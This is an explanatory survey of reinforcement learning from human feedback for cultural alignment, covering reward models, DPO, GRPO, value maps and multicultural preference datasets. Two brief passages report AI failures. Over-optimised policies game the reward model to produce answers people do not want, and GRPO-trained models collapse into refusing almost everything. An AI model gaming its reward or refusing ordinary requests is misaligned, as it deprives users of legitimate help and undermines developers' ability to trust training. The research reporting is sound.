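# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for cultural alignment, and the cost of reward models for diverse values

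## What RLHF is and how cultural bias enters it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, which is all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

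Cultural alignment means making a model's answers fit the norms, values and preferences of a given cultural group. RLHF matters for it because developers use this stage to ask people what they want from the model. They usually train one reward model on everyone's choices, so the finished model's values depend on who those people were and how training combined their choices.

### The three steps

A pretrained model continues text and does little else. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, teaches it to answer questions. Developers train it on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of each answer by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the language model treated as a rule for choosing answers, with adjustable weights $\theta$. The fine-tuned model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$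 in the formulas below, is the starting point for the next steps.

Reward modelling comes next. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt and a person (an annotator) picks one. Each such judgement is a comparison. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, for answer $y$ to prompt $x$; the $\phi$ stands for its weights. The Bradley-Terry model links these numbers to people's choices:

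$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores counts: adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

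$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r) \sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the set.

Suppose someone writes that their parents want them to turn down a job abroad. Answer A advises giving the parents' wishes great weight. Answer B advises taking the job and explaining the decision kindly. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, so the model predicts that 69 in 100 annotators would choose A. If an annotator chooses A, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$, and training widens the gap slightly. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$, and training pushes the scores the other way a little more than twice as hard.

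In the third step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of training prompts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when the two agree. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimized too strongly for its scores produces text that scores well but that people don't want.

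The size of $\beta$ matters for culture because it affects how strongly the trained policy favours the majority's answer. The exact solution to this problem is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose A over B, and the starting model writes A and B equally often and nothing else. The best-fitting reward gap is then $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy writes A 70% of the time, matching the annotators. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes A 99.98% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the general point that weak regularisation turns a small gap in reward into a large shift in probability, so errors in combining people's judgements grow at this stage.

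OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. Later recipes use far more data at each stage and repeat the stages.

### DPO, GRPO and generative reward models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so developers have one fewer network to train and store. Rearranging the formula for the exact solution gives the reward that any policy implies, which is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the prompt term cancels because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. DPO still assumes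 that a single reward explains everybody's choices.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) still uses reinforcement learning, but simplifies it by removing the additional network that the older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs to estimate how much reward to expect. For each prompt, the policy writes a batch of answers (the "group" in the name refers to these answers, not to people). The algorithm then makes answers that score above the batch's average more likely and the others less likely. The objective, as set out in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), also limits how far each update can go and keeps the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

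A generative reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and the answers, follows written instructions on how to judge them, and writes a verdict. It is cheap because it needs few or no new human comparisons, but the model's own values then replace the annotators'. Lambert reports that generative reward models still tend to score lower on reward model tests than ordinary ones, which return a number.

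### What studies count as culture

Researchers measure culture only through proxies. Most studies use country, some use language, and some use a position on a two-dimensional map. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, caution that these proxies are not interchangeable.

The map comes from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political, religious and cultural values that has run in waves since the early 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two dimensions capture much of the difference between countries. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the second how free people are from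 obligations to kin when they plan their lives. The same announcement describes the long drift of richer and better educated populations towards secular and self-expression values as moral progress, a value judgement that users of the map need not share.

*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ten survey indicators that determine a country's position on two scales of values. They are happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, an index of post-materialism, and an index of autonomy. According to *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), many people in a society near the survival end of one scale put security first, are not very happy, distrust others, would not sign a petition,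 and think homosexuality is never justifiable. In a society near the traditional end of the other scale, many people consider God very important, value obedience and faith over independence in children, and reject abortion.

Researchers place a language model on the map by asking it the same questions and processing its answers as if they were a country's. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuilt the map from the 88 countries with data on all ten questions. They standardised each country's average answers, found the two directions along which countries differ most, and rescaled these to match the published map.

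### Whose values current models reflect

Nguyen and Ahmad recount how studies in 2023 and 2024 found that language models lean Western. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models over-represent the opinions of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. Durmus and colleagues found the same year that gaps between countries persist even when the prompt names the country. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, and all five landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

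Nguyen and Ahmad repeated that last exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including the Chinese ones, all fell in its self-expressive half. Yi-6B scored 3.28 on that axis and the largest Qwen2.5 model in the test scored 3.38, close to GPT-4o's 3.66. On the traditional-to-secular axis the models ranged widely, from −1.72 to 3.96, so they share a lean only towards self-expression.

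The exact coordinates are not very reliable. Changing only the tone of the prompt, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between real countries. Nguyen and Ahmad also compared each model's variation across random seeds and rewordings with the spread between models, and found that the variation was larger than the spread for 49 of 117 model-question pairs.

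Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, used newer models and a wider set of questions. They put 101 items from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, in 13 combinations of language and country, and measured the distance to the human answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt didn't mention a country, the distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. Asking in the local language brought Gemini 0.012 closer to the human answers and moved the other three models slightly further away. Asking the model to predict how a person from the country would answer worked better, reducing GPT-5.4's distance from 0.343 to 0.270, but Claude's by only 0.019.

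These distances somewhat overstate the misfit. The study's 21,008 responses work out to one answer per question, country, model and prompt type, and a single answer cannot match the range of views in a population. The comparison between prompts is more informative and suggests that the models contain more information about other countries' values than their answers reflect when someone simply talks to them in a country's language. That information is uneven, since the gains came mostly on religion, gender roles and work, while trust in institutions and views on democracy stayed hard to predict.

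### Three things "representing a culture" can mean

A developer who wants to fix this lean has to decide what the fixed model should do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates three aims. Overton pluralism means the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. Steerable pluralism means the model can faithfully take on a given perspective when asked. Distributional pluralism means the model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

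Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the cases for broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and no change. A steerable model, instructed to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, reasons consistently from that priority. A distributional model, serving a city whose residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent among these positions, gives the three answers in about the same proportions. The distributional aim can be written as $P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$, where $M$ is the model, $H$ the humans and $g$ the group.

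A model that succeeds at one aim can fail at another, and one that matches a whole population can be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates matches the overall average of 50% but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Research on countries has covered the aims unevenly. Of the 29 works that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria, ten pursued distributional pluralism for countries or regions and seven pursued steerability, but none tested whether a model shows the range of views within a country.

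Standard RLHF is least suited to the distributional aim because its objective rewards the policy for producing the highest-scoring answer. In the job-abroad example, a small $\beta$ turned a 70-30 split into near unanimity. RLHF is easier to adapt for steerability, since a developer can train a separate reward model for each group or give a single reward model the group's name as input.

### Where the bias can enter

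Some cultural bias may enter through the pretrained model, before any human feedback is collected. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest. Across 54 prompts, the Llama group gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma group to words about relationships. The pretrained models already showed this difference, and it was hard to remove when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. They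 did not compare national cultures, but many cultures differ in a similar way. Two developers could therefore collect the same comparisons from the same people and still get reward models with different values if they started from different pretrained models.

Fine-tuning examples also bring in values, often by accident. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that Llama and Qwen models took on 550 contested questions during training. They fine-tuned one Llama model separately on two datasets, neither picked for its politics. WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, left that share unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

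Then there is the question of who gives the feedback. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected what the companies had disclosed by 2022. About half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic's were 68% white. OpenAI had also selected annotators partly for agreement with its researchers' judgements. This sits awkwardly with the simple story in which Western annotators make Western models. If half the annotators come from Manila and Dhaka and the model still lands near Protestant Europe, then their selection and instructions, or the earlier stages of training, probably count for more than their passports. (The figures are old, and they cover a small number of people.)

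Annotators can only choose between the answers they are shown. In the standard preference data that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, so the choices carried almost no information about values.

The last way bias enters is through disagreement between annotators. A single reward model has to give each answer one score. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that its predictions settle on the weighted average $\sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u$, where $p_u$ is the probability that group $u$ prefers the first answer and $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the feedback. If a group with 80% of the feedback prefers the first answer nine times in ten, and a group with 20% prefers it twice in ten, the reward model learns 0.76. That describes neither group, and it pushes the policy towards the first answer for both. Chakraborty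 and colleagues also prove that this must serve minorities badly. Halpern and colleagues add that, with many candidate answers, the learned scores rank each answer by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival. This favours answers that few people object to over answers that some people love and others reject. Many developers also reduce each comparison to its majority vote before training, which removes the minority's choices from the data.

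The training algorithm can amplify any remaining imbalance. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They varied one group's share of the answers in the training data from 0% to 100% and tried five sequences of fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. On questions covered in training, every sequence produced a model whose answers were more lopsided than its data. Sequences ending in GRPO amplified the imbalance least. Letting the model reason before answering removed most of the amplification, although the model still followed the majority in its data.

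### Why comparisons might correct it

The case for using feedback against cultural bias is that much of what a culture expects is tacit. A person may know at once that a reply to a grandmother is too blunt, or that a condolence message should mention God, but be unable to write down the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at stating formally what makes it acceptable, and RLHF requires only recognition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds two further advantages over having people write example answers. Comparing answers is much easier than writing them, so annotators need not be good writers. Comparisons also record what people want from a machine, which may differ from how they would behave themselves. Writing cultural rules by hand would require someone, probably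 the developer, to know them all.

This is less certain to work in practice. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning set the model's values, and preference training on standard data usually changed them little, although one variant of DPO raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. When they built a preference dataset whose chosen and rejected answers clearly differed in values, preference training did reshape the model's values, by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

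Liu and colleagues tested how hard it is to remove a model's political bias. They used eleven versions of a Llama model that agreed with Democrats over Republicans between 0 and 99% of the time. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data made every version even-handed. DPO on balanced data left each version close to where it had started, and the most extreme ones needed data with a clear majority from the opposing side. The study covered American political parties, so applying the result to countries is a guess. If it does apply, a developer who gives every culture an equal share of the comparisons and trains with DPO should expect much of the original Western bias to remain.

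## Collecting preference feedback from several cultures

A developer collecting comparisons from several cultures has to decide whom to recruit, which languages to use, which prompts and answers to show them, and how many people will judge each item. Three public datasets differ in these choices. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited people born in 75 countries to talk to language models in English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which covers five countries and five languages. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, had a handful of native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rate answers to questions about culture.

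| | PRISM | Community Alignment | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People giving feedback | 1,500 | 3,603 | 9, plus 9 who checked a sample |
| Languages | English | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese |
| Size | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 scored answers | 233,319 comparisons | 3,490 questions, 31,700 answers |
| Source of the answers | 21 models, sampled independently | One model, mostly asked for diverse values | Nine models, plus human-written answers |
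| Judges per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Usually 1 |

### Whom to recruit

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They drew British and American samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, then ran 33 smaller country studies with quotas that gave each world region a similar share. Each participant described their background and values in a survey, then had about six conversations with language models. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers per turn. Every score is linked to the profile of the participant who gave it, so researchers can regroup the data by country, religion or age. Some have used it to train reward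 models for single countries.

The choice of participants changed which models ranked highest. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. Random samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the ten best models.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small panel choosing one model for everybody. A panel of 100 white Americans tended to pick models that the US sample as a whole rated slightly higher than a representative panel's picks. A developer who checked only the average rating would therefore have preferred the white panel, even though its choices left non-white participants worse off.

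One remedy is to correct the makeup of the panel before training. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the lottery that selects citizens' assemblies, which draws a random panel that meets demographic quotas. They either trained only on the panel's preferences or kept everyone's and weighted each person by their chance of being drawn. They then judged the models against 75 principles that a representative American public had drawn up separately. Training on the panel alone ranked first under all six ways of combining the results, even though it discards data, and weighting did better than training without a correction. The quotas came from one country's population. There is no agreed population to match across countries, so a developer has to decide whether India should count as much as Italy or about twenty times more.

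Quotas are also hard to fill. Zhang and colleagues gave a data-labelling company targets based on the people who use generative AI in each country. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. A second round of recruitment and the selection of a balanced subset of 2,215 people brought age, gender and ethnicity close to the targets, but the annotators were still more educated than the targets required. All of them also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company's auditors read only English explanations. The Hindi and Portuguese data therefore leave out people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese.

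### Languages and prompts

PRISM's conversations are almost entirely in English, so they record what people around the world want from an English-speaking chatbot. In Community Alignment, two thirds of the comparisons are in four other languages, but the shared prompts in those languages are professional translations from English.

Translating prompts is a cheap way to get feedback in many languages, but the translated prompts still reflect the concerns of the people who wrote the originals. For the survey that preceded Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had to drop some prompts that made no sense abroad, such as how to get a good score on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Writing prompts in the local language doesn't guarantee cultural content either. Guo and colleagues reviewed Aya, a large collection of instructions written by native speakers, and judged only 457 of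 its 14,210 Arabic items to be about culture.

Existing sources gave the least coverage to social norms and everyday common sense, which locals rarely write down. Guo and colleagues asked international students to find social media posts about culture shock and write questions based on them. Native speakers then rated nine models' answers for cultural appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 10. The highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each question became a training pair. A second set of annotators rated a sample of 75 questions per culture, with high agreement (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

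Native speakers are better qualified to answer some questions than others. Japanese annotators could answer 87% of the questions on social norms without looking anything up, but only 17% of those on cultural entities, such as particular foods or places.

Guo and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on these pairs with DPO. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to 150 unseen questions per culture on the same ten-point scale. On Chinese questions, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3.78 to 4.88 and Gemma 2 9B from 6.49 to 6.89, but Mistral 7B improved only from 3.53 to 3.61. Preference training seems to require a model to have some cultural knowledge already. Models with enough of it could improve with little data. Training on a quarter of the Chinese pairs, drawn from fewer than 400 questions, could raise a model's score by 74%, with smaller models gaining most. Scores kept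 rising as the researchers added the rest.

#### Native or translated feedback

Training on CARE's native preference pairs gave better results than training on translated pairs in 19 of 20 direct comparisons across models and languages, even though the translated Japanese set was about 17 times larger than CARE's. Translated data sometimes lowered scores. Gemma's Chinese score fell from 6.49 to 6.38 after training on a Chinese translation of UltraFeedback, a general dataset whose preferences came from an AI model. In Arabic, native data had only a small advantage, and Llama scored slightly higher when trained on the translated set.

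CARE's advantage over the translated sets probably owes more to the subject of its questions than to the nationality of its judges. CARE is about culture, while the translated sets cover general helpfulness. A third dataset, HelpSteer3, helps to separate the two effects because it contains general preferences from people working in their own languages, without translation. In Chinese, it did worse than translated UltraFeedback on three of the four models, and it left Gemma, Qwen and Llama below their starting scores. A fairer test of translation would use the same cultural questions in two datasets, one with native speakers' judgements and the other with translated judgements from English speakers.

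Guo and colleagues also varied whose culture the questions were about. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs that were all about the local culture, all about foreign cultures, or half of each, keeping the total number of pairs the same. Foreign pairs alone lowered scores on the local culture, and the mixture gave the highest scores, so a developer building a Chinese reward model has some reason to include questions about other cultures, such as Germany's. The size of the benefit from mixing is unclear, because Guo and colleagues explain the gains from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic in two ways. In the introduction they attribute them to mixing, and in the results section to replacing foreign pairs with local ones.

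### Candidate answers

A representative panel is of little use if every answer it sees expresses the same values. Suppose a person's reward for an answer is $r = a v + b q$, where $v$ measures how traditional the answer is, $q$ how well written it is, and $a$ and $b$ how much the person cares about each. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that they choose the first of two answers is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(a(v_1 - v_2) + b(q_1 - q_2)\big)$$

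If both answers are equally secular, $v_1 - v_2 = 0$ and $a$ drops out. The choice then gives information about writing quality but not about tradition, however many such choices are collected. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, annotators cannot show which kind they prefer.

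#### The survey in five countries

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared what people want with what models write. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote four short answers to each of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast: two from opposite ends of a value dimension, one balanced between them, and a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. In 70% of these sets of answers, the dimension was one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Each person chose a favourite answer for 20 of the prompts.

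A secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0, and the average of a person's scores was their position on that axis. Choices between self-expression and survival values were scored the same way. Then 21 models gave free-form answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o placed these on the same scale by comparing them with the balanced answer.

People in every country were spread widely over the map, but nearly all the models fell in its secular, self-expressive quarter when writing in English. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers match 41% of human preference scores. This figure is the share of people who scored at or above the lowest model score on both axes. The models leaned less towards secular, self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

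The 41% excludes all choices of the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, which gave that side two chances to win. This is sensible, but it leaves out many cases in which people chose an ordinary answer when a more traditional one was available. With the default included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, though many in each country still lean towards survival values.

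Preferences looked much alike across the five countries, and nearly all the disagreement was within countries, perhaps because the prompts were so mundane. If this pattern holds, separate reward models for France and Brazil would learn roughly the same preferences from prompts like these. Differences between countries may still appear on prompts about religion or family duty, where the World Values Survey finds them.

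#### Asking for different answers

Developers usually produce candidate answers by sampling a model several times independently. Sets of four answers produced this way included at least one traditional answer in 15% of cases and at least one survival-oriented answer in 30%, averaged over the models. If the chance were the same for every prompt, about 4% of single answers would be traditional, since $1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$. A developer would then need about 23 independent answers for a 60% chance of including a traditional one. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably help.

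Zhang and colleagues instead prompted a single model to write a set of four answers representing diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because once the set includes one kind of answer, another of that kind becomes less likely. Traditional answers now appeared in 60% of sets and survival-oriented ones in 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither kind of value. The models could evidently already write such answers but rarely did so by default.

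The researchers then tested whether the wider choice helps training. They paired opening prompts from PRISM with answers sampled independently from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, or four deliberately diverse answers from one model. For each of the four values, GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that fit best, such as the most traditional or the most secular. Two Llama models then learned from these choices by prompting with ten examples, by supervised fine-tuning, or by fine-tuning followed by DPO or GRPO. The table shows the percentage of comparisons on the target value that the trained 70-billion-parameter model won against its original version, where 50 means no change. In each cell, the first figure is for PRISM's original answers and the second is for the diverse ones.

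| Method | Traditional | Survival | Secular-rational | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 51.6 → 58.5 | 52.3 → 53.0 | 50.4 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 86.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1 → 70.8 | 60.0 → 78.4 | 50.6 → 55.3 | 53.6 → 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 52.9 → 81.6 | 60.0 → 85.2 | 51.9 → 64.0 | 61.5 → 87.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 58.9 → 79.4 | 62.2 → 88.4 | 50.0 → 54.6 | 50.1 → 63.7 |

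Models learned far more from the answers of one model asked for variety than from PRISM's answers, which were sampled independently from 21 models. DPO benefited most consistently, while prompting worked well only for self-expression values. The gains were smallest for secular-rational values, where the model had little room to improve. The one exception was the smaller Llama model when prompted towards survival values. Its win rate was 49% using PRISM's answers and 43% using the diverse ones.

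Reinforcement learning with GRPO can also exploit thin data. When Zhang and colleagues used the independently sampled answers to reward survival or traditional values, the models tended to collapse into refusals, and some replied "no" to almost everything. The researchers had to raise $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to keep the models usable.

These experiments used no human preferences. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers solely by the values they expressed, and later judged the results. Real annotators also care about accuracy, tone and length, so their choices would be a weaker signal of values. The win rates measure movement towards a value, not whether the answers remained good. The experiment does show that independent sampling can hide value preferences even from a judge that looks only for them. This also fits what Bhatia and colleagues found with clearly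 contrasting answers.

#### The released dataset

Community Alignment uses this method with human annotators. Its 3,603 annotators were separate from the 15,000 survey respondents. They chose among four answers at each turn. In the opening turn, three answers were deliberately diverse and one was a default. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to model individuals. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

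The prompts in Zhang and colleagues' dataset are less contentious than PRISM's. Kirk and colleagues asked each PRISM participant to hold two conversations about their values, two about something controversial in their community, and two on any subject. Many of these conversations were about abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Zhang and colleagues had a model write the 1,146 prompts that many annotators would share, and told it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but then only one person judged the answers. The shared prompts are the part of the dataset best suited to measuring disagreement, but they cover subjects on which cultures may disagree least.

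### How many people should judge each item

With one judge per prompt, a developer can't tell whether two opposite choices reflect a difference between people or a difference between prompts. Assigning several judges to each prompt solves this, but the same budget then covers fewer prompts.

Research on evaluation suggests that tests need more raters per item than is common. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many raters a test needs to detect a real difference between two systems. When the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety judgements about conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxicity ratings. These numbers may not apply to training a reward model, which can pool information across prompts. Still, splitting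 ten judges among several cultures leaves two or three per culture, which is very few for estimating how opinion divides within each.

Developers can collect fewer ratings by using extra judges only on items where people are likely to disagree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends this. It reports moderate success at predicting the spread of ratings from the item alone, but the predictions were worst for items that split people into opposing camps, and models often underestimated that opposition. A developer who relied on these predictions would assign too few judges to items on which two cultures want opposite things.

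Asking judges only for their favourite answer doesn't record whether they also find the others acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that the winner's lead shrinks substantially once the analysis counts every answer that a majority accepts. PRISM's slider ratings keep some of this information, and ratings can be converted into comparisons later, but not the reverse. But one person's 70 may be another's 85, so scores are harder to compare between people than choices are.

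### What annotators earn and how to divide a budget

Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Before the platform's fees, that comes to about £15,750 for all 1,500 people, or 58 pence for each of the 27,172 sets of answers they judged. Annotators for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If they worked at the same pace as PRISM's participants, which is only a guess, their pay came to between $1.80 and $5.80 per comparison, or between $400,000 and $1.4 million for the whole dataset.

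At such prices, developers have a strong reason to let a language model predict most of the preferences and buy human judgements only where they help most. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, worked out how to divide the human judgements between people. They measure how well the training data represent person $i$ by

$$U_i = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \in J_i} \mathbb{E}\big[(Y_{ij} - \hat{p}_{ij})^2\big]$$

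where $M$ is the number of prompts, $\hat{p}_{ij}$ the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first answer to prompt $j$, and $Y_{ij}$ their real choice, written as 1 or 0. The sum covers only $J_i$, the prompts that the person has not judged, because a real judgement leaves no error. The method, called WAPA, repeatedly buys the judgement with the greatest estimated benefit, which is approximately

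$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the error that the judgement is expected to remove, estimated by comparing the model's prediction with those of other models. The weight $w_i$ lets a developer favour chosen people, $\rho$ sets how much priority goes to people the current data represent poorly, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant.

In the paper's main setting, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\rho = -5$. If two people have equal weights and $U$ values of 0.70 and 0.85, a judgement from the first is worth $(1.35/1.20)^6 \approx 2$ times as much as one from the second that removes the same amount of error. With $\rho = 1$, both judgements are worth the same.

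Ding and colleagues tested this on invented personas from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America, using synthetic preferences instead of human ones. Collecting 20% of the judgements gave the trained model 75 to 86% of the average improvement it would have gained from true labels for every comparison. The best competing method achieved 50 to 59%.

Favouring a chosen tenth of the personas by doubling their weight, with $\rho = 1$, gave them more than a third of the budget. Their representation in the data improved by 9 to 10 percentage points, but the average worsened. Combining the same weight with $\rho = -5$ kept about 4 points of that gain, and the average fell by no more than 0.2. These differences nearly disappeared in the trained models. On the two regions where the researchers compared four such settings, each measure varied by at most 0.13 points for personas seen in training, while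 WAPA's lead over random selection was at least 0.37. Picking informative comparisons therefore mattered more than deciding whom to favour, at least for synthetic people, whose preferences are probably more consistent than those of real people.

Small cultures are a further difficulty because a developer must first spend money to find out where the model misjudges them. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a method that spends part of the human budget on learning where the model errs, then concentrates the rest there. In a simulation with one group of 9,000 items and another of 1,000, the method beat uniform sampling only when the human budget was at least 20%. Its advantage was greatest when the smaller group made up less than a tenth of the items and the model's error rates for the two groups differed by more than 20%. These thresholds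 may not apply to training, because the method was meant to estimate each group's opinions accurately. Still, a developer who can afford only a few human judgements may do just as well by spreading them evenly.

### What developers have published about public input

The leading developers have consulted the public mainly about written rules for their models. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries for ten grants to test ways of gathering public views, and announces a plan to use such input in training. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Most respondents agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the rules they disagreed with.

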